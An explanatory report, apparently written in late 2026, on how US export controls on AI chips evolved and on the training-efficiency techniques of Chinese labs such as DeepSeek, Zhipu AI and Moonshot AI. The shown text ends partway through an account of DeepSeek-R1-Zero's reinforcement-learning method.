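# US chip export controls and the search for cheaper AI training methods in China

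## What was restricted, and what does training a language model need?

US export controls on AI chips require a licence, which is often refused, to supply China with advanced processors, the machines that make them or, since November 2026, large-scale remote use of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first of these rules in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. Over the same period, Chinese AI labs have published methods for training language models with less computing power. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, is the best known, mostly because of R1, a model it released in January 2025 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. A sister model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to do this by trial and error, without human-written worked solutions to copy.

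People disagree about whether the chip shortage led to these cheaper training methods, whether it matters for safety how much of a model's training consists of copying people, and whether two rival countries could both avoid using a useful but risky method. All three arguments depend on what training requires and which of those things the export controls restricted.

### What the stages of training consume

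A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It does this with a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting the parameters, which labs usually do in three stages.

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest. The model receives a vast body of text, most of it written by people for other purposes, and predicts the next token at every position. The training program scores the predictions with

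$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The program then works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower $L$, and moves every parameter slightly that way. After trillions of tokens the model has picked up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

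Supervised fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of prompts, each paired with a good answer. The lab pays people to write the answers or takes them from another model (training on another model's outputs is called distillation). As in pretraining, the model learns by imitation, making somebody else's text more probable.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own attempts. A scoring procedure gives each attempt $y$ a reward $r(y)$, and the program moves the parameters in the direction

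$$(r(y) - b)\,\nabla \log p(y),$$

where $b$ is something like the average reward of the attempts at that problem. The log-probability is the same quantity as in pretraining, but now it has a weight in front of it. An attempt that beat the average becomes more likely and one that fell short becomes less likely. The reward may come from a second model that has learned people's preferences, or from a fixed rule, such as whether the final answer matches the known one. The fixed-rule kind is called a verifiable reward. With it, a lab needs problems and a way to check answers, but nobody has to write out a solution.

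The training stages require quite different material from people. Pretraining uses enormous quantities of existing text. Supervised fine-tuning uses text that people must write for the purpose, which is slow and expensive per word. RL with verifiable rewards uses questions and answer keys.

They also differ in how much compute, or processing power, they need. Compute is measured in arithmetic operations or in chip-hours. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. (Each token takes about $2N$ operations to make the prediction and $4N$ more to work out the adjustments.) A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip at the centre of the first US rule, can do at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers,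 and a large training run might sustain 40% of that. At that rate, the run takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, or two and a half weeks on 10,000 chips. A fine-tuning set of 100,000 answers at 1,000 tokens each is 1/150,000 the size of the pretraining text, so one pass over it takes very little compute.

Training is limited by memory as well as arithmetic. The chips have to hold the model's parameters, the pending adjustments to them and some running averages that steady the process, which in a common setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter. For the 70-billion-parameter model that is 1.1 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The lab therefore has to split the model across at least 14 chips, even before storing any intermediate results. Those chips have to exchange data constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters too. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*,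 call memory capacity the most significant limit on training large models, and warn that the traffic between chips drastically slows a split-up run. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) instead treats processing speed as the usual bottleneck in training. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the main constraint depends on how many chips a lab has. For a university group with eight chips, the pressing problem is having enough memory to run the model at all. Once a lab has thousands of chips, the model fits in memory and processing speed determines how many weeks training takes.

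RL requires a model to generate a lot of text, which uses a chip differently from training on existing text. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. Reading them takes about 42 milliseconds of chip time on an H100, while the arithmetic for the token takes about 0.14 milliseconds. Labs narrow the gap by generating many answers at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. Even so, the Institute for Progress finds that memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory) is usually the bottleneck when a model is generating text. A lab that shifts its effort from pretraining towards RL with long written reasoning therefore also shifts its needs from arithmetic towards memory bandwidth, and the US rules have treated the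 two very differently.

### What the rules measured

The official aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence gathering and surveillance. The bureau had to define "advanced" chips by numerical limits, which it has changed repeatedly. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips in question, has built products to fit those limits.

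| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | How the rules reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | October 2022: arithmetic and link speed together |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | October 2023: arithmetic |
| H20 | about 150 | 4.0 | 900 | Below the 2023 limits; separate licence requirement from April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | October 2023 limits: arithmetic; since January 2026, case-by-case licences under ceilings on arithmetic and memory bandwidth |

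The H100 row follows Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*, and the H20's memory and link figures come from Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China, Adhering to US Export Regulations*. The H20's arithmetic figure is rounded and is consistent with the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which puts the H200's processing power at over six times the H20's. Some figures in other lists differ from the table's by a factor of two. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations for the H200, but that assumes a shortcut that skips zeros, which the export rules leave out of their count. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists the link speed as 450 because it counts only one direction.

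The first rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score 4,800 or more on a measure of arithmetic. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Multiplying by length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers, which it can process faster. The bureau's example of a chip at the limit does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. The H100 scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit, and its links run at 900 gigabytes per second. The chip provisions took effect on 21 October, and the bureau reviewed most license applications under a presumption of denial.

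The rule covered only chips that met both criteria, so Nvidia had to change only one to avoid it. It cut the speed of the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, left the 16-bit arithmetic and memory unchanged, and sold the result in China as the H800. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that this was legal. Buyers lost time whenever chips had to exchange data, and how much they lost depended on how well their engineers arranged the work.

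In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips below the limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, stopped using link speed as a criterion and kept the arithmetic score, under the name "total processing performance" (TPP). A TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a data-centre chip under the strictest control. This ended legal sales of the H800, which has the same TPP as the H100.

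The bureau also expected buyers to get around the limit by buying more, smaller chips, so it added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 fell under the strict control if its density was 5.92 or more. A second band, below the strict control, covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship data-centre chips in this band to China after notifying the bureau and waiting for a 25-day review, if no agency objected.

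Nvidia responded with the H20, which uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, roughly 814 square millimetres, but lacks most of its arithmetic capacity. The H20's TPP is at or just under 2,400 and its density is about 2.9, so it falls below both limits of the lower band. Neither limit covered memory or links, so Nvidia could restore the links to 900 gigabytes per second and give the chip more memory bandwidth than an H100 has.

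An H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed, which is hard to reconcile with Gupta and colleagues' claim that it has three-quarters of the H100's performance. At the same efficiency, the pretraining run described above would need roughly 29 million H20 chip-hours instead of 4.4 million. But an H20 can match or beat an H100 at work limited by memory speed, such as writing long answers. The 2023 rule restricted arithmetic speed, which pretraining needs most, but not memory speed, which matters most for generating text.

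The next change restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that AI processors depend on and that sit right beside them. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed it through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), effective on 2 December. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the restrictions covered every generation then in production. They targeted China's own chip industry, where Huawei's Ascend processors relied wholly on stacks imported from Korea. Rhodium Group also notes that Western media had reported the plan six months earlier, which gave Huawei ample time to stockpile. The rule required a licence for stacks shipped by themselves, but not for the same kind of memory inside a finished Nvidia H20.

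In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence to export the H20, which stopped sales. That summer it let Nvidia resume them, a reversal that Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* connects with bargaining over tariffs. The licence requirement stayed, and by December the Institute for Progress was describing approvals in only limited quantities. By then Chinese regulators had also banned imports of the H20, ostensibly to push buyers towards domestic chips.

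The much broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers. In May the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The H20 had been the upper limit of what Chinese firms could legally buy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) raised that limit substantially. Since 15 January 2026, the bureau has reviewed applications case by case, rather than presuming denial, for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. It is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so it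 has the processing power the H20 lacked and also reads memory faster than the H20.

Exporters still need a license, which comes with several conditions. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, and that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. *Regulations and Implications of Selling NVIDIA's H200 Chips* cites an estimate of about 2 million H200s sold in the United States, which would put the limit near 1 million. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment in the United States. The chips are made in Taiwan, so those bound for China have to go through the United States first.

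The Institute for Progress, which opposed the sales, estimated that a Chinese lab could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money. That figure compares the H200 with Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, when both calculate with 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot, so the extra cost grows if American labs learn to train that way.

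**November 2026.** All of these rules governed where chips went, and did not cover renting time on a chip in another country. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security held that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014. The 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips for their own data centres abroad without a licence, but it did not stop them from renting. When a commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could move their workloads to machines elsewhere, the bureau replied that it shared the concern and asked for more comments.

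The Bureau of Industry and Security responded three years later with an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency is still collecting comments. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop remote computing through third countries from being used to get around the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. Since 19 November 2026 a company has needed a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Facilities that share work over a network count as one data centre. The requirement still applies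 after the first sale, so a data centre that later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold also needs a licence.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or roughly 5,000 H20s. The cap applies to the size of the cluster but not to how long the customer keeps it. The earlier example run would take about eight months on 760 H100s, so a Chinese company can still rent enough chips abroad for experiments and smaller models, but would struggle to pretrain a large model at a competitive pace.

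The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau saw a risk that they would be diverted to China. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January.

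## How have Chinese labs trained large models on fewer and weaker chips?

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and later used as the base for R1. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed with slower links to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues note in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on what they learned about hardware, that Google, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance have built clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 nonetheless performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time.

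DeepSeek needed to combine several techniques to train large models on fewer and weaker chips, because most of its techniques save one resource (arithmetic, memory or the capacity of links between chips) but use more of another.

### Using a small part of a large model

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention lets a token use information from the tokens before it. A feed-forward network, a series of matrix multiplications, then processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters, and in an ordinary "dense" model every token passes through all of them.

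In a mixture of experts, a layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. V3 does this in 58 of its 61 layers. Each of the 58 has one shared expert, which every token uses, and 256 others. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, a router gives expert $i$ the score

$$s_i = \sigma(u \cdot e_i),$$

where $u$ is the list of 7,168 numbers that represents the token at that point, $e_i$ is a list of the same length that the router has learned for the expert, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The token goes to the eight experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion of them take part in processing any one token.

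This saves arithmetic. In the $6ND$ rule of thumb, $N$ becomes the number of active parameters, so pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That is roughly half of what the earlier 70-billion-parameter example needed, for a model almost ten times as large. Zhao and colleagues compare V3 with two dense models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training operations per token | Stored per token of text when running |
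|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 250 billion | 70 KB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 KB |

A mixture of experts doesn't save memory, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters. It can also leave the experts unevenly trained. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts early on, those experts improve and are then sent even more. The rest learn little, and the other chips sit idle until the ones holding the popular experts finish. Labs usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse because it pulls training away from predicting text. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler correction. It added an adjustable number to each expert's score when choosing the eight, but not when weighting their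 outputs. After every training step, it lowered that number slightly for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

### Storing less of the text so far

The last column of the table shows the effect of multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced in its previous model, V2. In ordinary attention, every token has a key, which later tokens match against, and a value, which it passes on when they match. Each layer has many parallel attention "heads", each with its own keys and values. While a model generates text, the chip stores all of these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read it again for each new one, so it takes up both memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates text.

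V3 stores one short list of numbers per token instead,

$$c_t = W h_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the token's full representation and $W$ is a matrix that the model learns in training. Other learned matrices rebuild the keys and values for all the heads from $c_t$. The list has 512 numbers, plus 64 that carry the token's position. At two bytes each, over 61 layers, that makes 70,272 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens then takes up 9 gigabytes, where Llama 3.1 405B would need 66, most of the memory on an H800.

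V3's attention method needs extra arithmetic when the model generates text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, calculates that V3's attention takes as many operations as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. This is worthwhile on an H800, which has arithmetic capacity to spare while it waits for memory. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI, notes that DeepSeek chose V3's number of attention heads to fit the H800, and that the same number is unsuitable for other hardware. The H20 has nearly the opposite balance to the H800, with strong memory and weak arithmetic.

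V3 can also produce two tokens each time it reads its parameters. During training, it learned to predict the next two tokens instead of only one. In use, a small extra module guesses the second token, and the main model checks that guess while making its next prediction. Zhao and colleagues found that the main model accepted 80 to 90% of the guesses, which made text generation 1.8 times as fast.

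### Calculating with 8-bit numbers

Labs have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers. An H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and these numbers take up half as much memory and half as much capacity on the links between chips. The US score for chips already adjusts for the length of the numbers, so a lab that learns to train with shorter ones can do more operations on a chip without changing the chip's legal status.

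Training with 8-bit numbers is difficult because 8 bits can represent only 256 different values. The standard approach scales a whole matrix so that its largest number just fits into the available range. But a single unusually large number then pushes the ordinary ones so close to zero that 8 bits can barely represent the differences between them. DeepSeek instead used a separate scale for each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 by 128 parameters, so an outlier could reduce precision only within its own group or block.

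Multiplying matrices also means summing thousands of products, and DeepSeek found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision in the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. The engineers solved this by moving the total into a more precise 32-bit register after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at 16 or 32 bits.

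DeepSeek tested the 8-bit method on two smaller models, trained on about a trillion tokens, and compared them with 16-bit versions. The training loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result, about the difference expected from chance alone. According to Zhao and colleagues, no large open model had used 8-bit training before, though closed labs may well have done so without publishing it.

### Moving data over slow links

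V3's biggest engineering problem was moving data to and from its experts. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips, with eight in each of 256 machines. An H800 can send about 200 gigabytes per second in each direction to chips in the same machine, but only 50 to chips in other machines. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so a token's data usually had to go to other machines and back.

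Epoch AI worked out how bad this could get. Suppose that every token goes to its eight experts over the slow links between machines, as 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, in all 58 layers. For the whole pretraining run, that takes

$$\frac{2 \times 8 \times 7{,}168 \times 58 \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{2{,}048 \times 50 \times 10^{9} \text{ bytes per second}} \approx 11 \text{ days}.$$

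This counts only sending data to the experts in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions. The experts' results also have to be sent back, and the backward pass, which calculates adjustments to the parameters, needs similar transfers. Epoch AI concluded that these transfers alone could easily take longer than the roughly 55 days of V3's pretraining.

DeepSeek first reduced the traffic between machines. It limited the router to choosing each token's eight experts from at most four machines. One copy of the token crossed the slow network to each machine, and faster internal links passed it on to the right chips. DeepSeek also sent tokens out as 8-bit numbers. The four-machine limit and the 8-bit format each halve Epoch AI's figure for the outward trip, together reducing it from 11 days to under three. DeepSeek kept the return trip at 16 bits to preserve the accuracy of the results.

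DeepSeek then arranged for most of the remaining data to move while the chips were calculating. Moving data took about as long as calculating, so without this overlap each chip would have been idle for around half the time. A scheduling method called DualPipe has every chip work on two batches of text at once. While the chip calculates attention or runs experts for one batch, the network carries the other batch's tokens. DeepSeek had also divided the model's layers into 16 stages on different chips, and the later stages have nothing to do until the first work arrives. DualPipe shortens that wait by feeding in batches at both the first and last stages. Zhao and colleagues report that a training step lasted 19.9 seconds, of which chips spent 2.1 seconds waiting for work from other stages.

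DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that splits individual matrices across chips, which then have to swap partial results in every layer. The method works well on H100s with fast links inside the machine, but Zhao and colleagues call it inefficient on the H800. DeepSeek could train without tensor parallelism only because the company had cut memory use in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

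All of this used some of the chips' capacity. Up to 20 of the processing units on each H800 handled only communication, and the engineers wrote parts of the communication code in Nvidia's low-level instruction language.

Even after this effort, V3's training used only about 23% of the chips' peak speed, by Epoch AI's estimate. Zhao and colleagues report 39 to 44%, depending on how they count attention, but they measure against the peak for 16-bit numbers, which is half the 8-bit peak. Against the 8-bit peak, their figures come to about 20 to 22%, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

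Each H800 did around 400 trillion useful operations a second, about the rate assumed in the earlier example for an H100 training a dense model with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling, the restricted chips trained a complicated model at about the same operations per second as unrestricted chips training a simple one. V3 was cheaper to train than a dense 70-billion-parameter model mainly because it needed fewer operations per token.

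### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reports that pretraining its model took 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had understated the cost, as some commentators suspected. The number of operations can be calculated from the published size of the model and its training data, and the reported hours are, if anything, high for such a model. The utilisation figures also suggest that the cost was not understated.

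The $5.576 million covers one successful training run, not the full development of V3. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It therefore excludes any earlier failed runs, although DeepSeek reports that the final run never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. The figure also excludes salaries, overheads, the cost of buying the chips and building the data centre, and the reinforcement learning that later produced R1.

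The omitted experiments included the 8-bit test, in which the larger of the two models had 230 billion parameters. Based on V3's figures, training that model twice on a trillion tokens, once in each format, would have taken at least 220,000 chip-hours, or about $450,000, and the test informed only one design decision. Renting all 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 an hour would cost $36 million, and V3's final run used them for less than two months.

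### Cheaper attention for long texts

V3's design reduced the compute needed for pretraining, but attention over long texts still required a lot of computation, which became a bigger problem once models began to reason at length. With ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total work. Attention therefore takes a growing share of compute when models write long chains of reasoning, work for hours as agents, or train by reinforcement learning on long attempts.

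DeepSeek's answer was sparse attention, which it describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small, fast component called the lightning indexer first gives every earlier token $s$ a relevance score for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j} \, \max(0,\; q_{t,j} \cdot k_s).$$

Here $k_s$ is a short description of the earlier token, the $q_{t,j}$ are several short queries from the current one, and the $w_{t,j}$ are their weights. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or about one in 60 at the end of a 128,000-token text. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but with few heads and 8-bit numbers.

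DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model from the V3 family rather than training a new one from scratch. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict how much weight full attention gave each token. It then switched the model to sparse attention and trained all of it on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% of the number used in V3's original pretraining. The new version scored about the same as the old one on standard benchmarks and four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents.

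**GLM-5.** Zhipu AI adopted the method for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and adapted the model using only 20 billion tokens. According to its report, the method cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long sequences, which halves the GPU cost of handling 128,000 tokens. This reduction is much smaller than the sixtyfold cut in the number of tokens that the main attention reads, probably in part because the indexer's own computation still grows with the square of the sequence length.

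Zhipu AI tested other ways to reduce computation on a model with 9 billion parameters. In one, half the layers could use only the most recent 4,096 tokens, and the score on a long-text benchmark fell from 75 to 45. Sparse attention, which Zhipu AI tested on a different small model, lost only 0.35 points at the same length. The *GLM-5* report overstates this result when it calls sparse attention "lossless by construction", because the indexer can miss a token that matters and the report's own results vary by task. On questions about documents of 128,000 tokens, switching to sparse attention raised the score on one test from 79.7 to 86.0 and lowered it on another from 66.3 to 63.0.

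The larger model in DeepSeek's next generation, V4, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and can take in a million tokens at once. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some of its layers merge each small group of neighbouring tokens into a single cache entry, then apply sparse attention to those entries. Other layers merge much larger groups and attend to all of the resulting entries. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens unmerged, since those tend to matter most for predicting the next word.

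DeepSeek estimates that V4, when processing a text of a million tokens, needs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 does and 10% of the cache. It calculated these figures rather than measuring them on a chip, and the advantage shrinks for shorter texts. DeepSeek did not use these savings to train with less computation. V4's larger model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, three times as many as V3's.

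**Kimi K3.** Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, took a different route with Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active. Most of its layers have no growing cache at all. They use Kimi Delta Attention, in which each head keeps a single matrix $S$ of fixed size, 128 by 128, and updates it with every token:

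$$\tilde S = \mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \tilde S + \beta_t\, k_t \left(v_t - \tilde S^{\top} k_t\right)^{\top}.$$

In the first step, the layer shrinks the old information in each row of the matrix. Each row has its own rate $\alpha$, which depends on the current token, so some rows can keep information for a long time while others lose it quickly. In the second step, the layer looks up what the matrix returns for the new token's key $k_t$, compares that with the new value $v_t$, and writes in the difference, scaled by $\beta_t$. The work per token stays the same regardless of the text's length.

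But 16,384 numbers cannot hold a million tokens exactly, so Moonshot kept DeepSeek-style latent attention in about a quarter of the layers. Those layers can still look up a precise detail from far back. The blogger codepointer calculates in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3's cache grows by 27 KiB per token, compared with 105 KiB if all 93 layers used latent attention. For a million tokens, that means about 28 gigabytes instead of 107. Below roughly 2,900 tokens, K3's design uses more memory, because the fixed matrices take up their full space from the first token.

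Moonshot reports a 2.5-fold improvement over its previous model, Kimi K2, in "scaling efficiency", or roughly how much capability a model gets from a given amount of compute. In its launch post, the company credits the new attention method and several other changes, including better training data and a mixture-of-experts design that activates only 16 of its 896 experts, but it does not separate their effects (Kimi, 2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another lab's model, provides some outside evidence for the attention method. In its tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, Kimi Delta Attention beat a similar method with a single fading rate per head by 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics. These results support the quality of the method but do not confirm the 2.5-fold improvement.

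### Moving to Huawei's chips

Besides making better use of the chips they have, labs can replace American chips with Chinese ones, especially Huawei's Ascend processors. They have made more progress with running finished models on Chinese chips than with training new ones. Zhipu AI optimised GLM-5 for seven Chinese chip families, including Ascend, from the low-level code to the software that serves users.

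DeepSeek tested V4's new software for overlapping communication with calculation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. With this software, a chip starts work on a small group of experts as soon as their tokens arrive, while the next group's tokens are still on their way. DeepSeek reports that this made running a model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning. It also calculated that V4 needs one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second to hide the data transfer behind the calculation, and that faster links bring little benefit. A Chinese chip designer could use that ratio to decide how much of a chip to devote to links.

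Some training has moved to Ascend as well. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models on an Ascend SuperPOD, a Huawei system that links many of its processors into one machine. The training was full-parameter, meaning it adjusted the entire model rather than a small add-on. Post-training has also become a larger part of the work. It took 0.2% of the chip-hours for V3, but for V3.2 DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on it as on pretraining.

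Pretraining is still the larger job, and it is harder to move off Nvidia chips. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the chance of a failure rises in proportion to the size of the system. They worry most about undetected calculation errors, which can spread through a long run and damage the model. Much of the software also has to be rewritten, because code like V3's communication routines depends on Nvidia's own instructions. This rewriting may be getting easier. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the Moonshot team's work on optimising low-level chip code, and Moonshot has tested the finished model on such work with chips from Nvidia and another, unnamed maker. But better code does not increase Huawei's supply of chips, or of the imported memory that its processors have relied on. Pretraining DeepSeek's next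 model, V5, on Ascend chips is so far only a plan.

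## How was DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained by reinforcement learning alone?

DeepSeek made R1-Zero from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been pretrained. It gave V3-Base questions with checkable answers and reinforced the attempts that reached the correct answer. DeepSeek left out worked solutions because human ones often skip the checking and backtracking that a model would benefit from learning.

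DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper it released in January 2025 and revised for *Nature*, which published it that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Most of what outsiders know about the training settings and cost comes from the revised paper and its supplement.

### Comparing answers with each other

Reinforcement learning needs a baseline to compare each attempt's reward with. The standard method for language models, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called a value model, to supply it. The value model takes a partly written answer and predicts the reward that the finished answer will get.

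The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. Training one the size of V3 would take about 10.7 terabytes of memory by the rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter, or about a quarter of the memory on the 512 H800s that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Long answers also make it hard for the value model to predict the final reward from a partial answer, because the model being trained may make a mistake and correct it a page later.

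Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024, does without the value model. It has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average of those answers as the baseline. For R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and a rule gave each one a reward $r_i$. The program then calculated an "advantage" for each answer,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

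where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer gets a weight of $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. The program raises the probability of the four correct answers and lowers that of the twelve wrong ones, with about a third as much force on each wrong answer as on each correct one.

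How strongly GRPO reinforces or discourages an answer depends on how hard the question is for the model. If only one answer in 16 is correct, it gets a score of +3.87. If 15 are correct, each gets +0.26, and the single wrong answer gets −3.87. When all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct answer includes a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too. It becomes less likely only if, over many questions, it appears more often in wrong answers than in correct ones.

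DeepSeek generated answers in large rounds of 8,192, then split each round into 16 batches of 512 and updated the model once per batch. By the last batch, the model had already changed since it wrote the answers. GRPO allows for this by maximising, averaged over the answers,

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $i$, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Raising a good answer's probability above $1+\varepsilon$ times its original value, or lowering a bad answer's below $1-\varepsilon$ times, therefore does not improve the training objective. This limits how much a single batch can change the model.

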